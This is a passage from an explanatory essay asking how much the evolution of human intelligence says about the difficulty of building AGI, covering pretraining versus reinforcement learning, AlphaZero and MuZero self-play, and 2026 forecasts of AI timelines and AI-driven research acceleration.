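Someone with the combination to a five-dial lock written on a card can open it in one try, while someone guessing at random needs about 100,000. The success of the person with the card shows that the lock can be opened, but not that its combination was easy to guess. In the same way, the success of language models is hardly evidence that human intelligence evolves easily on other planets.

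It is still good evidence about how hard AGI will be to build, because engineers can use the knowledge people have already written down. People get similar help. In the table, a child needs only about 10^24 operations to grow up, partly because genes supply a brain that is ready to learn and adults then pass on most of what the child knows.

Models inherit less human knowledge in areas where people have written little down. Published research mostly records the approaches that worked, and seldom those that a good researcher considered and dropped. That may be one reason why models are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research, although nobody has shown this. Physical skill is probably another gap, since people learn skills such as tying knots mainly by practice.

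After pretraining on text, models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining scores, but Radar Digital reports that they reached 130, 133 and 140 points on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than its o3 model, but o3 had much more reinforcement learning and scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. Reinforcement learning is closer than pretraining to what evolution does, because it rewards success without showing the model how to succeed. But it starts with a model that has already absorbed a great deal of human knowledge, and people usually design the tasks and decide what counts as success.

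### Learning without human examples

Games provide the clearest test of what search can find unaided. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It knew the rules but had no human games to study, and it started from random moves and became stronger than the best existing programs. A later DeepMind system, MuZero, planned without built-in rules. It learned to predict the parts of the game that mattered for choosing a move, and it also mastered a set of Atari video games.

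These systems show that a machine can discover excellent strategies that nobody taught it, in far less time than people took to develop theirs. They had three advantages that are rare outside games: a clear winner, unlimited practice, and opponents that improved as fast as the learner. Their designers also supplied the network and the method of searching through possible moves.

None of these systems learned to hold a conversation or plan a research project. As far as anyone knows, every AI system with broad abilities has learned from human examples. Self-play therefore answers only part of the objection about human text. It shows that learning from scratch can work very well within a narrow field, but not whether engineers could have produced general intelligence that way, the question that would matter most to a biologist comparing AI with evolution.

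### How much an argument from evolution is still worth

Forecasters have largely stopped relying on evolution. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because models were completing longer tasks. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and the forecasters' dates had become only slightly earlier.

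The forecasts moved much further in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers some time in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

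Their methods include extending recent trends in research judgement, programmers' output and the share of research done by AI. Several of these trends come from a single company, and the METR estimate influenced the forecast more than any other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace much of the estimate. The exact year therefore deserves less confidence than the direction of the change.

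Other forecasts are later. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, before most of the progress described here. Its median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human jobs, and changes in wording could move an answer by 10 to 15 years. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in what counts as AGI and when the forecasts were made.

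Evolution is still relevant, because the success of AI so far rules out only those obstacles that engineers would already have met. Suppose that, some years ago, a person thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AGI needs some design too rare for engineers to find. They put 40 points of this on abilities that machines have since acquired, such as using language and writing programs, and 10 points on abilities that machines still lack. Ruling out the 40 points leaves 10 for such an obstacle and 50 for none, so the chance of an obstacle falls to 10 out of 60, or 17 per cent. The figures are invented, but a real forecaster's estimate should also fall, and what remains of it should mostly concern whatever machines still do badly.

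Good judgement about what to work on is the obvious candidate for such an obstacle. Anthropic thinks it unclear whether today's training methods can produce it, and describes a possible future in which progress stalls for that reason, though it considers this unlikely. Evolution gives little support to the worry, because the last stage on the way to human judgement looks mostly like brain enlargement. There is even more reason for optimism about physical skill, because animals in many separate lineages evolved the ability to handle objects and find their way through a complicated world. The history of life is still some of the best evidence available about abilities like these, which machines have not yet mastered and which are poorly recorded in text.
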